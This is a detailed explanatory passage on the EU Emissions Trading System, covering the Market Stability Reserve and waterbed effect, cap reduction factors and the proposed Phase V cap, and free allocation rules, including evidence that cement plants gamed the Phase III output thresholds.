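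In their projection, the number of allowances in circulation stays above 600 million until 2040, when it reaches about 120% of that year's cap. Keeping the 24% rate would make little difference, because the number in circulation would mostly lie in the band where governments withhold the whole excess anyway. Keeping the thresholds fixed would have a more noticeable effect.

These calculations date from July and assume that invalidation ends on 1 January 2027. The October deal hardly changes the projection of allowances in circulation, since invalidation affects only allowances already in the reserve, but it does change the estimate of total supply. Graichen and colleagues put the potential supply for 2031–2040 at 7.3 billion allowances, 35% more than the 5.4 billion tonnes of emissions in their scenario. That supply includes about a billion allowances from the reserve, of which 200 million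 are now set aside for new plants.

If the limit stays at 700 million, the reserve can hold only that many of the remaining 800 million allowances when Phase V begins. That alone lowers the potential supply to 7.2 billion, still 33% above emissions. The difference would grow during the 2030s, because any allowances added to a full reserve would expire instead of being held for later release. Öko-Institut's separate forecast of about a billion allowances in the reserve at the end of Phase IV is also too high under the new limit, unless it includes those set aside for new plants. Most of the oversupply that Graichen and colleagues warn about would still remain, because its largest source is the slower fall in the cap, which would add 1.6 billion allowances. EU leaders want a deal on the July proposal by the end of March 2027.

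## Whether the reserve steadies the market

Before 2018, a government that closed a coal-fired power station early did not reduce total emissions under the EU cap. The station no longer needed allowances, their price fell a little, and plants elsewhere emitted more. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one side of a waterbed only moves the water to the other. The same effect applied to subsidies for wind farms and to national carbon charges, such as the one Britain introduced in 2013, which added £18 a tonne to the allowance price for its power stations.

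The effect was never quite certain. The campaign group Sandbag (2016) pointed out that a large surplus might make a tighter cap look cheap and lead governments to agree to one later, so that plants would never use some of the freed allowances. Beck and Kruse-Andersen (2018), in *Endogenizing the cap in a cap-and-trade system*, accept that this could happen but consider it very hard to trace a negotiated cap to any one national policy.

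### How much of a saved tonne disappears

Invalidation weakened the waterbed effect, as Perino (2018) explained in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*. A plant that emits less leaves more allowances in circulation, so the reserve takes in more, and any it holds above its limit expire. The total number of allowances plants can ever use therefore depends on how many they leave unused along the way.

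Suppose a power station emits 100,000 tonnes less in 2020. The count of allowances in circulation rises by 100,000, and at an intake rate of 24% governments withhold 24,000 of them. That leaves 76,000, of which they withhold another 24% the following year, and so on until the intake stops. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2021), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, assumed two years at 24% and eight at 12%, with the last intake around 2030:

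Share of the saving that other plants can still use = 0.76² × 0.88⁸ ≈ 0.21

About 79,000 allowances disappear, and other plants eventually use the remaining 21,000. The same saving would remove only 47,000 in 2025, and it would remove none in 2030. These figures ignore the saving's effect on the allowance price.

The intake rate stayed at 24%, and ten years at that rate would have left other plants only 6% of the saving. The band that the EU added in 2023 strengthens this effect while it applies, because governments then withhold every allowance above 833 million. The number of allowances in circulation was inside the band at the end of 2025, so each tonne saved that year takes one allowance out of the auctions. That allowance should expire at the start of 2028, when the reserve is due to exceed even its new limit. Once the number in circulation falls below 833 million, a saved tonne removes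 no allowances unless the number later rises above that threshold again, so the climate benefit of the same saving can drop from a full tonne to zero within a year.

*The impact of the Market Stability Reserve on the EU ETS* (Perino, 2019) lists forecasts of when the intake would stop, ranging from the early 2020s to about 2040. The German think tank Agora Energiewende was too confident when it declared, in a joint paper with Öko-Institut, that the waterbed effect was over.

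A national policy can also save less than it appears to. If a country closes a coal-fired station, its neighbours may burn more coal to sell it electricity. Perino and colleagues call this internal leakage and combine it with the waterbed effect:

Cut in total emissions = local cut × (1 − leakage) × (1 − waterbed effect)

If the closure saves 100,000 tonnes and the neighbours emit 60,000 more, leakage is 0.6. With a waterbed effect of 0.21, total emissions fall by about 32,000 tonnes. If the neighbours' stations are dirtier and emit 120,000 tonnes more, total emissions rise by about 16,000 tonnes. Under the old fixed cap, the total would have stayed the same in both cases. Subsidies for renewable energy avoid this problem because the extra electricity also replaces imports.

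### Savings announced years ahead

If a government announces in 2020 that it will close its coal-fired stations in 2040, traders expect allowances to be less scarce in the 2040s. Holding them becomes less attractive, so today's price falls and plants emit more now. Fewer allowances then remain in circulation, so governments withhold fewer of them, and a smaller number expire. The economist Knut Einar Rosendahl described this effect in 2019.

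Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021), in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*, set it out in a model with two periods:

Total emissions = allowances issued in both periods − cancelled share × allowances banked in the first period

In the table's example, the cancelled share is one half and a lower price raises emissions equally in both periods. A government policy reduces plants' need for allowances by 90 tonnes, either now or later.

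| Change in tonnes or allowances | Saving of 90 tonnes now | Saving of 90 tonnes later, announced now |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions now | −60 | +60 |
| Emissions later | +30 | −30 |
| Allowances banked | +60 | −60 |
| Allowances cancelled | +30 | −30 |
| Total emissions | −30 | +30 |

The immediate saving lowers the price enough for plants to emit 30 tonnes more in each period, which cancels two thirds of the saving. The later saving lowers the price further, and plants emit 60 tonnes more in each period. Total emissions are higher than if the government had done nothing.

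Gerlagh and colleagues simulated the actual rules and found that a one-tonne saving announced and made in 2020 reduced total emissions by 0.97 tonnes. A one-tonne saving announced in 2020 but made in 2048 or later raised total emissions by 0.86 tonnes. The increase was smaller if the announcement came in 2025 or 2030, because the announcement then had fewer years to reduce banking.

The size of this second effect is doubtful. In the simulation, the reserve takes in allowances every year until 2048, but the count was already close to the intake threshold at the end of 2025. The simulation also assumes that firms plan decades ahead, but in a survey for Vivid Economics, about a third of covered firms said they would buy more allowances in advance if they expected prices to rise. The effect could still occur even if covered firms don't plan far ahead, because a few well-funded investors could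 move the price for everyone.

*Endogenous Emission Caps Always Induce a Green Paradox* (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2019) proved that whenever supply depends on the number of banked allowances, some reductions in demand will raise total emissions. Governments can prevent this by cancelling a matching number of allowances when they announce a policy, as Germany planned to do for its coal phase-out.

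Expectations can also make the reserve err in the other direction. If firms expect a much tighter cap, they cut emissions early and bank more allowances. The count rises, so governments withhold allowances even though firms are already preparing for scarcity. Vivid Economics warned of such counterproductive interventions, which can happen because the count does not show why firms are holding allowances.

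### What the simulations predict

Even before the EU added invalidation, economists disagreed about whether the reserve would steady prices. Beck and Kruse-Andersen review three studies of the original design. One found that the reserve would stabilise prices, and the other two found that it might make them more volatile.

Gerlagh and colleagues also saw a danger in the sudden jump in the reserve's intake at 833 million. Near that threshold, the market could settle at either of two prices, depending on what traders expected each other to do. A large firm could buy allowances to raise the price slightly, so that other plants emitted less and the count crossed the threshold. It could then sell at a profit once the reserve had withdrawn supply. The 2023 reform removed this jump, but not the one at 400 million.

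Gerlagh and colleagues simulated that 3.6 billion allowances would be invalidated by 2030, and they cite a similar forecast of 3.3 billion by the market analysts Refinitiv. The EU had already invalidated about 3.4 billion by January 2026.

Long-run results depend much more on assumptions. In the same simulation, 6.9 billion allowances are invalidated by 2059. Beck and Kruse-Andersen estimated that the 2018 reform would cut emissions by about 14% over the life of the system, but by less than 3% up to 2030. The early effect is small because firms had banked so many allowances that they would not have needed most of the invalidated ones until much later.

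In an earlier model by Perino and Willner, the limit on the reserve cancelled allowances for only a short time. Beck and Kruse-Andersen trace the difference to assumptions about technology and about the return firms require for holding allowances. If firms require a high return, they bank fewer allowances and the reserve stops taking them in sooner. If clean technology keeps getting cheaper, emissions fall, the surplus lasts and the limit cancels more allowances. Sweden's National Institute of Economic Research found that the limit would raise emissions in the short run, because its model had a single firm that accounted for its own influence on the reserve. Beck and Kruse-Andersen consider this unrealistic, since each real firm is too small to have much influence.

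All these simulations predate the fixed limit that has applied to the reserve since 2024, so their long-run totals no longer apply under the current rules.

### Why the price rose from 2018

The price had already risen to around €15 in 2018, according to Agora Energiewende, before the reserve withheld its first allowance. Expectations of future scarcity must therefore have driven much of the early rise.

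It is harder to say which expectations mattered, because traders learned at the same time that the same reform would double the intake rate, introduce invalidation and make the cap fall faster. Vivid Economics reviewed research and the views of analysts and traders, and found some agreement that the main cause was the prospect of stricter climate policy. It concluded that the reserve had reinforced this expectation but was not the primary driver. Backloading and the limits on offset credits had also helped to restore confidence.

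Gerlagh and colleagues calibrated their model by choosing a 2019 price of €21 with the reserve and €7.50 without it. The larger role this gap appears to give the reserve is therefore an assumption and is not evidence of what caused the price rise.

### A price trigger instead of a count

With a price floor, governments refuse to sell allowances below a set price. If the floor is €60 and demand at that price is weak, some allowances stay unsold. A price corridor adds a ceiling, at which governments sell extra allowances. Carbon markets in North America already use both.

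A price trigger would respond correctly to a coal closure announced for 2040. The news lowers today's price, and if the price reaches the floor, governments sell fewer allowances. Under the EU's rule, the same news shrinks the count and leads governments to sell more. Perino and colleagues show that when supply rises smoothly with the price, the timing of a saving makes no difference:

Waterbed effect = responsiveness of demand to price ÷ (responsiveness of demand + responsiveness of supply)

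If supply and demand respond equally to price, other plants undo half of any saving. Under a fixed cap, supply does not respond, so they undo all of it. With a price corridor, other plants undo none of a small saving when the price is at the floor or ceiling, and all of it when the price is in between. If there is a 40% chance that the price will end up at one of these limits, the expected waterbed effect is 60%. Gerlagh and colleagues therefore suggest avoiding a rigid floor by auctioning gradually fewer allowances as the price falls.

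In a 2018 interview with the University of Hamburg, Perino argued for a minimum price and called the new rules "ludicrously complicated and yet generally ineffective". The EU has since invalidated billions of allowances, so "generally ineffective" now seems wrong. The complaint about complexity is easier to defend, since the EU has added a band to the rule and may soon add another, along with thresholds that move every year.

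Defenders of the count point first to law and politics. EU governments can adopt an emissions cap by majority vote, but an EU-wide tax needs unanimity, and opponents can portray a minimum price as a tax. The Commission also held that the market should set the price. Aïd, Cannerozzi and Ferrari write in *A Stationary Mean-Field Model for Carbon Market Stability Reserve* (2026) that the Commission designed the reserve without considering what the price would be. In its 2014 proposal, the Commission defended the count as a more direct measure of imbalance than economic growth, fuel prices or the weather. A price floor also requires legislators to agree on a figure, and a price may be low because cutting emissions has become cheap.

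The EU has nonetheless accepted a price trigger in ETS2, its separate market for road transport and buildings. *EU deal tightens carbon pricing rules to curb volatility in road transport*, in The Brussels Times, reports that a provisional deal in June 2026 would double the release from that market's reserve to 40 million allowances when the price exceeds €45 in 2020 prices. This weakens the claim that price triggers are unacceptable in principle. But the ETS2 trigger protects buyers from high prices, and a price floor would be harder to sell politically because it would keep prices up.

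### Thresholds made for a larger market

The Commission settled on 833 million and 400 million allowances after consulting market participants, who had seen an orderly market between those levels. Allowances were held in such numbers mainly for hedging, mostly by power companies that had sold electricity years ahead. Vivid Economics expected this demand to shrink as power stations burned less coal and gas, and found the future needs of industry and investors much less certain.

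Aïd and colleagues tried to calculate the best thresholds. In their model, a regulator wants the number of spare allowances to be low and steady but enough for firms to operate, and each intervention has a cost. The resulting thresholds were of the same order of magnitude as the EU's. The band in which the regulator should do nothing was wider when demand for allowances was less predictable, while the frequency and length of recessions mattered little. Separate thresholds for booms and recessions brought almost no benefit over a single pair, and the volume of intervention differed by less than 0.6%.

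This supports a simple rule, but only for a market of constant size. The model has no shrinking cap, no invalidation and no carbon price, and its regulator can act at once, whereas the EU's reserve responds slowly.

Graichen and colleagues worry about the shrinking cap because it would end up well below the intake threshold under the July 2026 proposal. They project that the count will stay roughly stable but exceed the threshold from 2033, because the threshold keeps falling. Governments would then start withholding allowances again even though no new surplus had appeared. If emissions fell faster than projected, as they have in earlier phases, the weaker reserve might not stop a new surplus from building up.

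Releases would also become large relative to the market. The original release of 100 million allowances was about 5% of yearly emissions. By 2040 the maximum release would be about 61 million, or a fifth of that year's EU cap. Errors in the count would matter more too. Graichen and colleagues estimate that the official count is about 80 million higher than the number of allowances available to the market. If that gap persisted until 2040, when releases would start below an official count of about 245 million, the supply available to firms would have to fall to about 165 million before the reserve released any allowances.

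## How the cap is tightened: the linear reduction factor and rebasing

The cap falls each year by a number of allowances set in advance by law. This number is a percentage, called the linear reduction factor, of a base amount derived from the average yearly allocation in Phase II. Because the base does not shrink along with the cap, the yearly cut stays the same until legislators change the factor or the system's coverage changes.

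### A percentage of a fixed base

With a base of 2,000 million allowances and a factor of 4.4%, the cap falls by 88 million a year, so anyone can work out when it will reach zero. That cut is about 5% of a cap of 1,800 million, but 29% of a cap of 300 million. If the cut were instead 4.4% of the previous year's cap, it would be 79 million after a cap of 1,800 million and 13 million after a cap of 300 million, and the cap would approach zero without reaching it.

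News coverage often confuses the linear reduction factor with the cap's year-on-year percentage fall. Dwyer (2026) writes in *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate website Carbon Brief, that under the July 2026 proposal the cap would fall by 3.7% a year in 2031–2035. That is the proposed factor, but in 2031 it would cut the cap by about 9% from the previous year.

The table gives the factors so far, with the base and the yearly cut in millions of allowances. The bases are calculated from the caps the Commission published for 2013, 2021 and 2024. The table leaves out aviation, which has its own small cap.

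| Years | Factor | Base | Yearly cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 1.74% | 2,199 | 38.3 |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% | 1,955 | 43.0 |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% | 2,045 | 87.9 |
| From 2028 | 4.4% | 2,045 | 90.0 |

Each increase in the linear reduction factor followed a tougher climate target. The 2018 reform set the factor at 2.2% to bring emissions in the system 43% below their 2005 level by 2030, and the 2023 reform roughly doubled it when the target rose to 62%.

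Raising the linear reduction factor has brought the cap's end date forward by much more than one might expect. At 1.74%, the EU would have issued its last allowances in 2067. A factor of 2.2% brought that forward to 2057. Under the present rules, the cap will be about 825 million allowances in 2030 and will then fall by 90 million a year. That would leave about 16 million allowances to issue in 2039 and none in 2040, which is why some sources give 2039 as the end date and others 2040.

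### New sectors and Britain's departure

The base has changed three times, always because the system's coverage changed. It started at 2,033 million allowances, the Phase II average. Adding new industries such as aluminium in 2013, and including Croatia, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway in the total, raised it to 2,199 million.

Britain's departure lowered the 2021 cap from 1,768 million allowances to 1,572 million. This reduction of 196 million was much larger than British plants' emissions, which were about 120 million tonnes in 2019, because the Commission had removed Britain's share of the historical base, which dated from a time when the country burned far more coal. The remaining plants therefore had a tighter cap relative to their emissions, although nobody had voted to tighten it. Power stations in Northern Ireland stayed in the EU system, and Dwyer reports that the EU and Britain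 are negotiating a link between their two markets.

Shipping joined in 2024 and added 78.4 million allowances to that year's cap. Ships on the covered voyages had emitted an average of about 90 million tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019. Legislators subtracted 4.3% of that figure three times, as if shipping had been in the system since 2021. The linear reduction factor now applies to the 90 million as well.

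The cap can grow without loosening the system if newcomers need as many allowances as are added for them. The July 2026 proposal would add more flights, smaller ships and, from 2031, municipal waste incineration. Incineration emits around 40 million tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide a year, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Operators would need allowances for a quarter of these emissions for 2031 and for all of them from 2034, and the cap would rise in parallel.

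### One-off cuts

In 2023 the cap was 1,486 million allowances, while plants emitted about 1,100 million tonnes. The Market Stability Reserve was withholding much of the difference from auction, but the cap on its own required no cuts because it was nearly 400 million above emissions.

A steeper slope closes such a gap slowly. At 4.3% of the base without shipping, the cap falls by 84 million allowances a year. If emissions had stayed where they were, the cap would have taken almost five years to reach them, and roughly 700 million more allowances would have accumulated by then. If emissions had also fallen, it would have taken longer.

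Rebasing lowers the cap by a fixed amount in one year and every year after. The 2023 reform took 90 million allowances out of the cap in 2024 and another 27 million in 2026, on top of the usual yearly cuts. By the end of 2030, the first cut will have applied for seven years and the second for five, removing 765 million allowances in total.

| Allowances removed by the 2023 reform, in millions | 2024–2026 | 2024–2030 |
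|---|---|---|
| One-off cuts | 297 | 765 |
| Higher factor, compared with 2.2% | 246 | 1,161 |

The one-off cuts tightened the cap more in the first three years, but the higher linear reduction factor tightens it more over the whole period because its effect grows every year. The second row leaves out shipping.

In 2021 the Commission proposed a linear reduction factor of 4.2% and wanted the cap to end up where it would have been if that factor had applied from the start of Phase IV. Three years at two extra percentage points of a 1,955 million base come to 117 million allowances, which equals the one-off cuts of 90 million and 27 million combined. The Commission had looked at what plants emitted when it reset the cap for Phase II, but the EU did not set the size of these cuts that way. The rebasing made up for the reform's late start but left most of the gap between the cap and emissions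 in place.

A bigger one-off cut would have allowed a smaller annual reduction. By a rough calculation, removing about 410 million allowances in 2024, close to the gap that existed in 2023, and leaving the factor at 2.2% would have produced the same cap in 2030. The cap would then have lasted until 2048, and the argument about what happens in 2039 might never have arisen. But firms would have lost the allowances at a few months' notice, soon after an energy crisis, rather than over seven years. Legislators put most of the tightening into the annual reduction, which continues at the same pace after the 2030 target is met.

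### The proposed cap for Phase V

The Commission's proposal of 17 July 2026 would lower the factor to 3.7% for 2031–2035 and to 1.7% from 2036. The 1.7% figure is based on the EU buying up to 260 million international credits. If suitable credits are unavailable, the factor from 2036 would be 2.7%.

On the present base, the cap would fall by about 76 million allowances a year until 2035 and then by 35 million a year, or 55 million without the credits. The next table shows the resulting caps in millions of allowances, excluding aviation and the sources that the proposal would add.

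| Year | Present rules | Proposal | Proposal without credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 825 | 825 | 825 |
| 2035 | 376 | 447 | 447 |
| 2039 | 16 | 308 | 226 |
| 2040 | 0 | 273 | 171 |
| Last year with new allowances | 2039 | 2047 | 2043 |

Graichen and colleagues reach similar end dates. According to OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts*, the carbon analyst Mark Lewis said the plants could keep emitting for almost a decade longer than under the present rules.

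A factor of 1.7% would be close to the Phase III factor, but it would apply when the cap is far smaller. The annual cut of 35 million allowances would be about 8% of the cap in 2035 and 11% in 2039. Under the present rules, the cut would be 11% of the previous year's cap in 2031, 19% in 2035 and 46% in 2038. The proposal would therefore keep the annual percentage cut fairly even, while the present rules would make it rise sharply.

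### The case for a slower decline

The European Commission argues that the 4.4% factor was meant to speed up cuts in this decade and that extending it would be unrealistic. A cap of zero around 2040 would also go beyond the EU's climate law, which requires a 90% net cut across the whole economy by then and so allows some emissions. Cement works and chemical plants will probably produce some of these, because their processes release carbon dioxide even when they run on clean energy.

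The employers' federation BusinessEurope argues that the prospect of no new allowances after 2039 is already deterring firms from building plants meant to run longer than that, according to the newsletter Carbon Risk. A cement kiln or steel furnace planned today could easily operate into the 2050s. Contrary to what the newsletter suggests, emissions could continue after new allowances end, because plants could still use banked allowances and the reserve could release more. The remaining stock would be shrinking and probably very expensive.

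Jos Delbeke, a former head of the Commission's climate department, worries that price spikes may become more likely as the cap shrinks and fewer allowances are left to trade (Insurance Journal, *EU to Soften Emissions Curbs on Companies in Flagship Market*, 2026). He recommended adjusting both the reserve and the pace of the yearly cuts.

These are good reasons to change the slope before the cap reaches zero. They give much less guidance on how far to flatten it, or on whether the change has to start in 2031, when the cap would still be around 750 million allowances. Loosening the cap would also hurt firms that invested early because they expected scarcity, since the allowances they saved would be worth less.

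### Whether the proposal creates too many allowances

The potential oversupply of 35% that Graichen and colleagues at Öko-Institut calculate for 2031–2040 rests on the following figures, in millions.

| Source of supply, 2031–2040 | Allowances |
|---|---|
| Cap under the present rules | 3,500 |
| Slower fall in the cap | 1,600 |
| Surplus carried over from Phase IV | 600 |
| Allowances in the reserve | 1,000 |
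| Sales to fund early industrial investment | 400 |
| Extra allowances matched by carbon removal | 250 |
| **Total** | **about 7,300** |
| **Emissions on the target path** | **5,400** |

The first two lines add up to 5,100 million, less than the 5,400 million tonnes that plants, ships and airlines would emit. Emissions in this scenario are above the proposed cap in every year except 2040. In 2035, the cap would be slightly stricter than the range consistent with the EU's Paris Agreement pledge. The new slope alone would therefore not oversupply the market. The excess appears once the other four sources are added.

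The reserve is the most doubtful of them, because Graichen and colleagues project that the number of allowances in circulation will not fall low enough before 2040 for the reserve to release any. They call 7.3 billion a theoretical supply. Without the reserve's billion, supply would be about 6.35 billion, or 18% above emissions. That figure is the better guide to what plants could use, and the surplus is still large for a market whose cap is meant to force difficult investments.

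The emissions figure is also open to question, because it comes from the Commission's modelling for the 2040 target and describes what plants should emit, not what they are forecast to emit. The surplus will be bigger if plants cut emissions faster than this and smaller if they cut more slowly, in which case the price will be higher and the EU may miss its target.

Another risk is that the allowances for carbon removal may not raise enough money. The Commission would sell them and spend the revenue on removing an equal amount of carbon dioxide from the air. In its modelling, capturing carbon dioxide from burning plant material costs €148 to €171 a tonne, and filtering it directly from the air costs €251 or more. At an allowance price of €80, selling 250 million allowances would raise €20 billion, enough to remove at most 135 million tonnes. An extra ten million allowances set aside to top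 up the fund would barely change this. The allowance price would have to roughly double to pay for removing all 250 million tonnes.

Other estimates differ in what they cover. Dwyer reports that WWF expects two billion tonnes of extra emissions from the proposal and that Michael Bloss, a Green member of the European Parliament, expects 1.4 billion. The caps in the table above imply an increase of 1.3 billion allowances over the decade. Graichen and colleagues' figure of 1.6 billion is probably higher partly because their cap includes the flights and ships that the proposal would add.

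Graichen and colleagues want the factor to stay at 4.4% until at least 2035. If it then dropped to 1.7% as proposed, the cap for the decade would be about 570 million allowances lower than under the Commission's plan. That is less than a third of the 1.9 billion excess they calculate, but more than half of the excess without the reserve. A one-off cut of 57 million in 2031 would remove the same number over ten years, and the cap would still last into the 2040s.

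### Negotiations up to December 2026

Governments were divided before the proposal came out. Dwyer reports that in March ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, called the system an "existential risk" for key industries, and that Italy had earlier asked the EU to suspend it. France and others wanted a slower path to zero. Spain, the Netherlands and five more countries warned the Commission against gutting the system.

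Within a week of the proposal, ten governments said it did not go far enough, Agence Europe's *ETS* reported. They were Bulgaria, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. When environment ministers discussed the review on 12 October, Spain defended a demanding path for the cap, according to Europa Press' *España defiende mantener la ambición del mercado europeo de CO2* (2026).

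Peter Liese, Parliament's lead negotiator and a member of its largest group, the centre-right EPP, supports the slope itself. He had recommended a factor of 3.4% in March, and OPIS reports that traders had come to expect that figure, so the Commission's 3.7% was stricter than the market had assumed. In EPP Group's *ETS reform can protect jobs and achieve climate goals* (2026), Liese nevertheless welcomed the proposal as good for both the climate and jobs.

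Ireland, which chairs the governments' negotiations until the end of 2026, proposed a compromise in mid-November. It would ease the conditions for free allowances and let plants cover part of their emissions with international credits in a trial from 2031 to 2035, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). The Commission had wanted the use of credits to start in 2036, and not by the plants themselves. Environmental groups said these concessions could undermine the 2040 target, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

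The cap for Phase V was still under negotiation in early December. Ireland wanted governments to agree on a position by the end of the year, and Liese told Argus Media that he would try to get Parliament to do the same. The two sides would then have until the end of March 2027, the deadline set by EU leaders, to agree on a common text.

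## How free allowances follow plants that grow, shrink or close

As the cap falls, the EU has fewer allowances to give away and more reason to check that they go to plants that are still producing. Since 2013 it has calculated each plant's share with a single formula:

Free allowances per year = benchmark × historical activity level × carbon leakage factor × scaling factor

The benchmark is a number of allowances per tonne of product. The historical activity level is the plant's yearly production in an earlier base period. In Phase III this was the higher of its median output in 2005–2008 and in 2009–2010. For 2026–2030 it is the plant's average output in 2019–2023. The carbon leakage factor is 100% for industries at high risk of moving abroad. For most others it is 30% until 2026 and then falls to zero by 2030.

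The scaling factor keeps total free allocation within a limit (López Hernández, 2026, *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*). Auctions must account for 57% of the cap. If the plants' combined claims exceed what remains, the Commission cuts all of them by the same percentage. The factor was 94.27% in 2013 and fell to 78.01% by 2020, partly because a court ruling forced the Commission to recalculate it. For 2021–2025 it was 100%, so the Commission made no cut. The EU can now use a buffer of up to 3% of the cap before it scales claims down, and the most efficient 10% of plants under each benchmark are exempt from any cut.

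Since 2026, free allocations to cement, steel and a few other industries have been multiplied by a further factor, because the EU now charges importers of these goods for the carbon emitted in making them. The factor falls from 97.5% in 2026 to 51.5% in 2030 and zero in 2034, as this border charge replaces free allocation.

The table applies the formula to a cement works with a historical activity level of one million tonnes of clinker, the intermediate product that accounts for most of cement's emissions. It assumes a scaling factor of 100% after 2025.

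| Year | Benchmark | Scaling factor | Border-charge factor | Free allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.766 | 94.27% | None | 722,000 |
| 2020 | 0.766 | 78.01% | None | 598,000 |
| 2026 | 0.656 | 100% | 97.5% | 640,000 |
| 2030 | 0.656 | 100% | 51.5% | 338,000 |

If the works emits 800,000 tonnes a year throughout, it has to buy 78,000 allowances for 2013 and 462,000 for 2030.

### Updating the benchmarks

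The first benchmarks reflected the most efficient 10% of plants in 2007 and 2008. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* sets the values for 2026–2030 by measuring how far the best plants had improved by 2021–2022 and assuming they keep improving at the same pace.

The starting benchmark for grey cement clinker was 0.766 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker, and the best plants averaged 0.689 in 2021–2022. That is a fall of 10% in 14 years, or about 0.72% a year. Extending that rate to 20 years, up to 2027–2028, gives a fall of 14.4% and a benchmark of 0.656. Even the best plants therefore receive slightly too few allowances unless they keep improving.

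The law requires benchmarks to fall by at least 6% and at most 50% over 20 years, and these limits can leave a benchmark far from what the best plants emit. The best blast furnaces emitted 1.360 tonnes per tonne of hot metal, the liquid iron used to make steel. That was more than the original benchmark of 1.328, but the minimum cut still lowered the benchmark to 1.248. In newsprint, the best mills had cut their direct emissions to 0.018 tonnes per tonne of paper. The 50% limit kept the benchmark at 0.149, so these mills can receive about eight times as many allowances as they need.

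The fiercest dispute was over the two fallback benchmarks, which give allowances per unit of heat or fuel to processes that have no product benchmark of their own. Both reached the 50% limit and are 34% lower than in 2021–2025. Spain's industry minister wanted separate values for different temperatures, because a single value applies to very different industrial processes. Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania asked the EU to keep all benchmarks at their old level.

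The Commission updates the benchmarks by a mechanical method, but it and governments can still change the results when they dislike them. López Hernández reports that the new values reduce free allocation by more than 16% on average compared with 2021. Industry would still receive enough free allowances to cover about 75% of its emissions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation*. The Commission had softened the update by continuing to count emissions from electricity use in 14 benchmarks, which is worth about €4 billion to industry. Three weeks after adopting the new values, it proposed raising the heat and fuel benchmarks again for the same five years, a change worth €6 billion.

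### Closing a plant

Most governments in Phases I and II stopped issuing allowances to plants that closed. They reasoned that a closed plant has no emissions to cover, and they wanted to avoid rewarding firms for moving production out of the EU. Harrison, Radov and Klevnas add a legal reason in *Allocation and Related Issues for Post-2012 Phases of the EU ETS* (2007), a study for the Commission. Only a plant with an emissions permit could receive allowances, and a closed plant had to lose its permit by the time its government drew up the next allocation plan. Even a government without a closure rule therefore stopped the allocation when the next phase began.

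Losing free allowances on closure gave owners a reason to keep old plants open. Suppose a plant loses €1 million a year, after counting the value of the allowances it uses, and receives 100,000 free allowances a year worth €20 each. If the owner can keep the allowances after closing the plant, closing saves €1 million a year. If closing means losing them, the owner would give up €2 million a year in allowances to avoid a €1 million loss, so the owner keeps the plant running. The higher the allowance price, the longer it pays to keep the plant open.

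Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan found the same effect when they simulated the American cement industry. Closure rules kept old, inefficient plants open longer, but also reduced carbon leakage for a while. The reduced leakage makes the rules hard to dismiss, because keeping a plant open may be better for the climate if its output would otherwise move to a dirtier plant abroad.

Some governments used transfer rules, which let an owner who closed a plant keep its allowances by building replacement capacity. Owners could then replace an old kiln with a new one without losing allowances, but an owner who closed a plant to leave a shrinking market still lost them. The rules also gave existing firms an advantage over newcomers, which had no old plant to close.

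Governments also had to define closure. Harrison and colleagues note that a plant could count as closed when it lost its permit or when its production fell below a set level, and that temporary shutdowns are hard to tell from permanent ones. An owner who has to keep a plant "open" may only need to run it a little.

### The Phase III steps

In Phase III the EU tried to deal with nearly idle plants by adding steps to the allocation formula, so that a plant's output in one year determined what share of its normal allocation it received the next.

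| Output as a share of historical activity | Share of normal allocation |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 100% |
| 25% to just under 50% | 50% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 25% |
| Below 10% | None |

The plant in the earlier table would have been due 722,000 allowances for 2013. If it expected to make only 400,000 tonnes of clinker in 2012, it would have lost half of them, worth about €2.9 million at €8 each. It could have kept them all by making another 100,000 tonnes. The extra emissions would have cost about €640,000, so the plant would have gained overall if it lost less than €22 a tonne on the extra clinker, before counting the cost of emissions.

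*EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) looked for this behaviour at 246 clinker plants. Cement suited the test because construction had collapsed in much of southern Europe, leaving many plants close to a threshold. Plants do not publish their output, but clinker production and emissions move together so closely that the researchers could infer output from emissions.

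They then estimated what each plant would have produced in 2012 without the thresholds, using national cement consumption, economic output and plant features such as size and whether it was on the coast. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times to see how uncertain the estimates were. They also separated plants in countries where cement consumption in 2011–2012 was less than 70% of its 2007 level from plants in countries where it was at least 70%.

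In 2012, unusually many plants in the countries with low demand were operating just above 25% or 50% of their historical level. The researchers estimated that 50 of the 117 plants there should have lost allowances, but only 20 did. Plants across the EU made 6.4 million tonnes of extra clinker, or 5% of total output, and emitted 5.8 million tonnes more carbon dioxide. Output was 28% higher in Spain and 56% higher in Greece than it would otherwise have been. There was no clear increase in countries where demand had held up.

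Firms had several ways of getting rid of the clinker. Some moved production between their own plants. One Portuguese company raised one plant's output from 34% to 64% of its historical level, while its two other plants produced less but stayed above 50%. Clinker exports from the low-demand countries more than tripled in a year, from 1.9 to 6.2 million tonnes, and much of it went to Africa and Latin America. Firms also used more clinker in their cement in place of cheaper and cleaner materials such as slag. In Spain, clinker's share of cement rose from 76% to 82%.

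The next table shows how many free allowances cement plants would have received for 2013 under different rules, in millions.

| Rule | Free allowances |
|---|---|
| Fixed allocation without thresholds | 144.5 |
| Thresholds, if no plant had changed its output | 123.2 |
| Thresholds, as plants actually responded | 138.1 |
| Allocation in proportion to output | 98.2 |

The thresholds should have reduced free allocation by 15% but reduced it by only 4%. Allocation in proportion to output would have reduced it by 32%.

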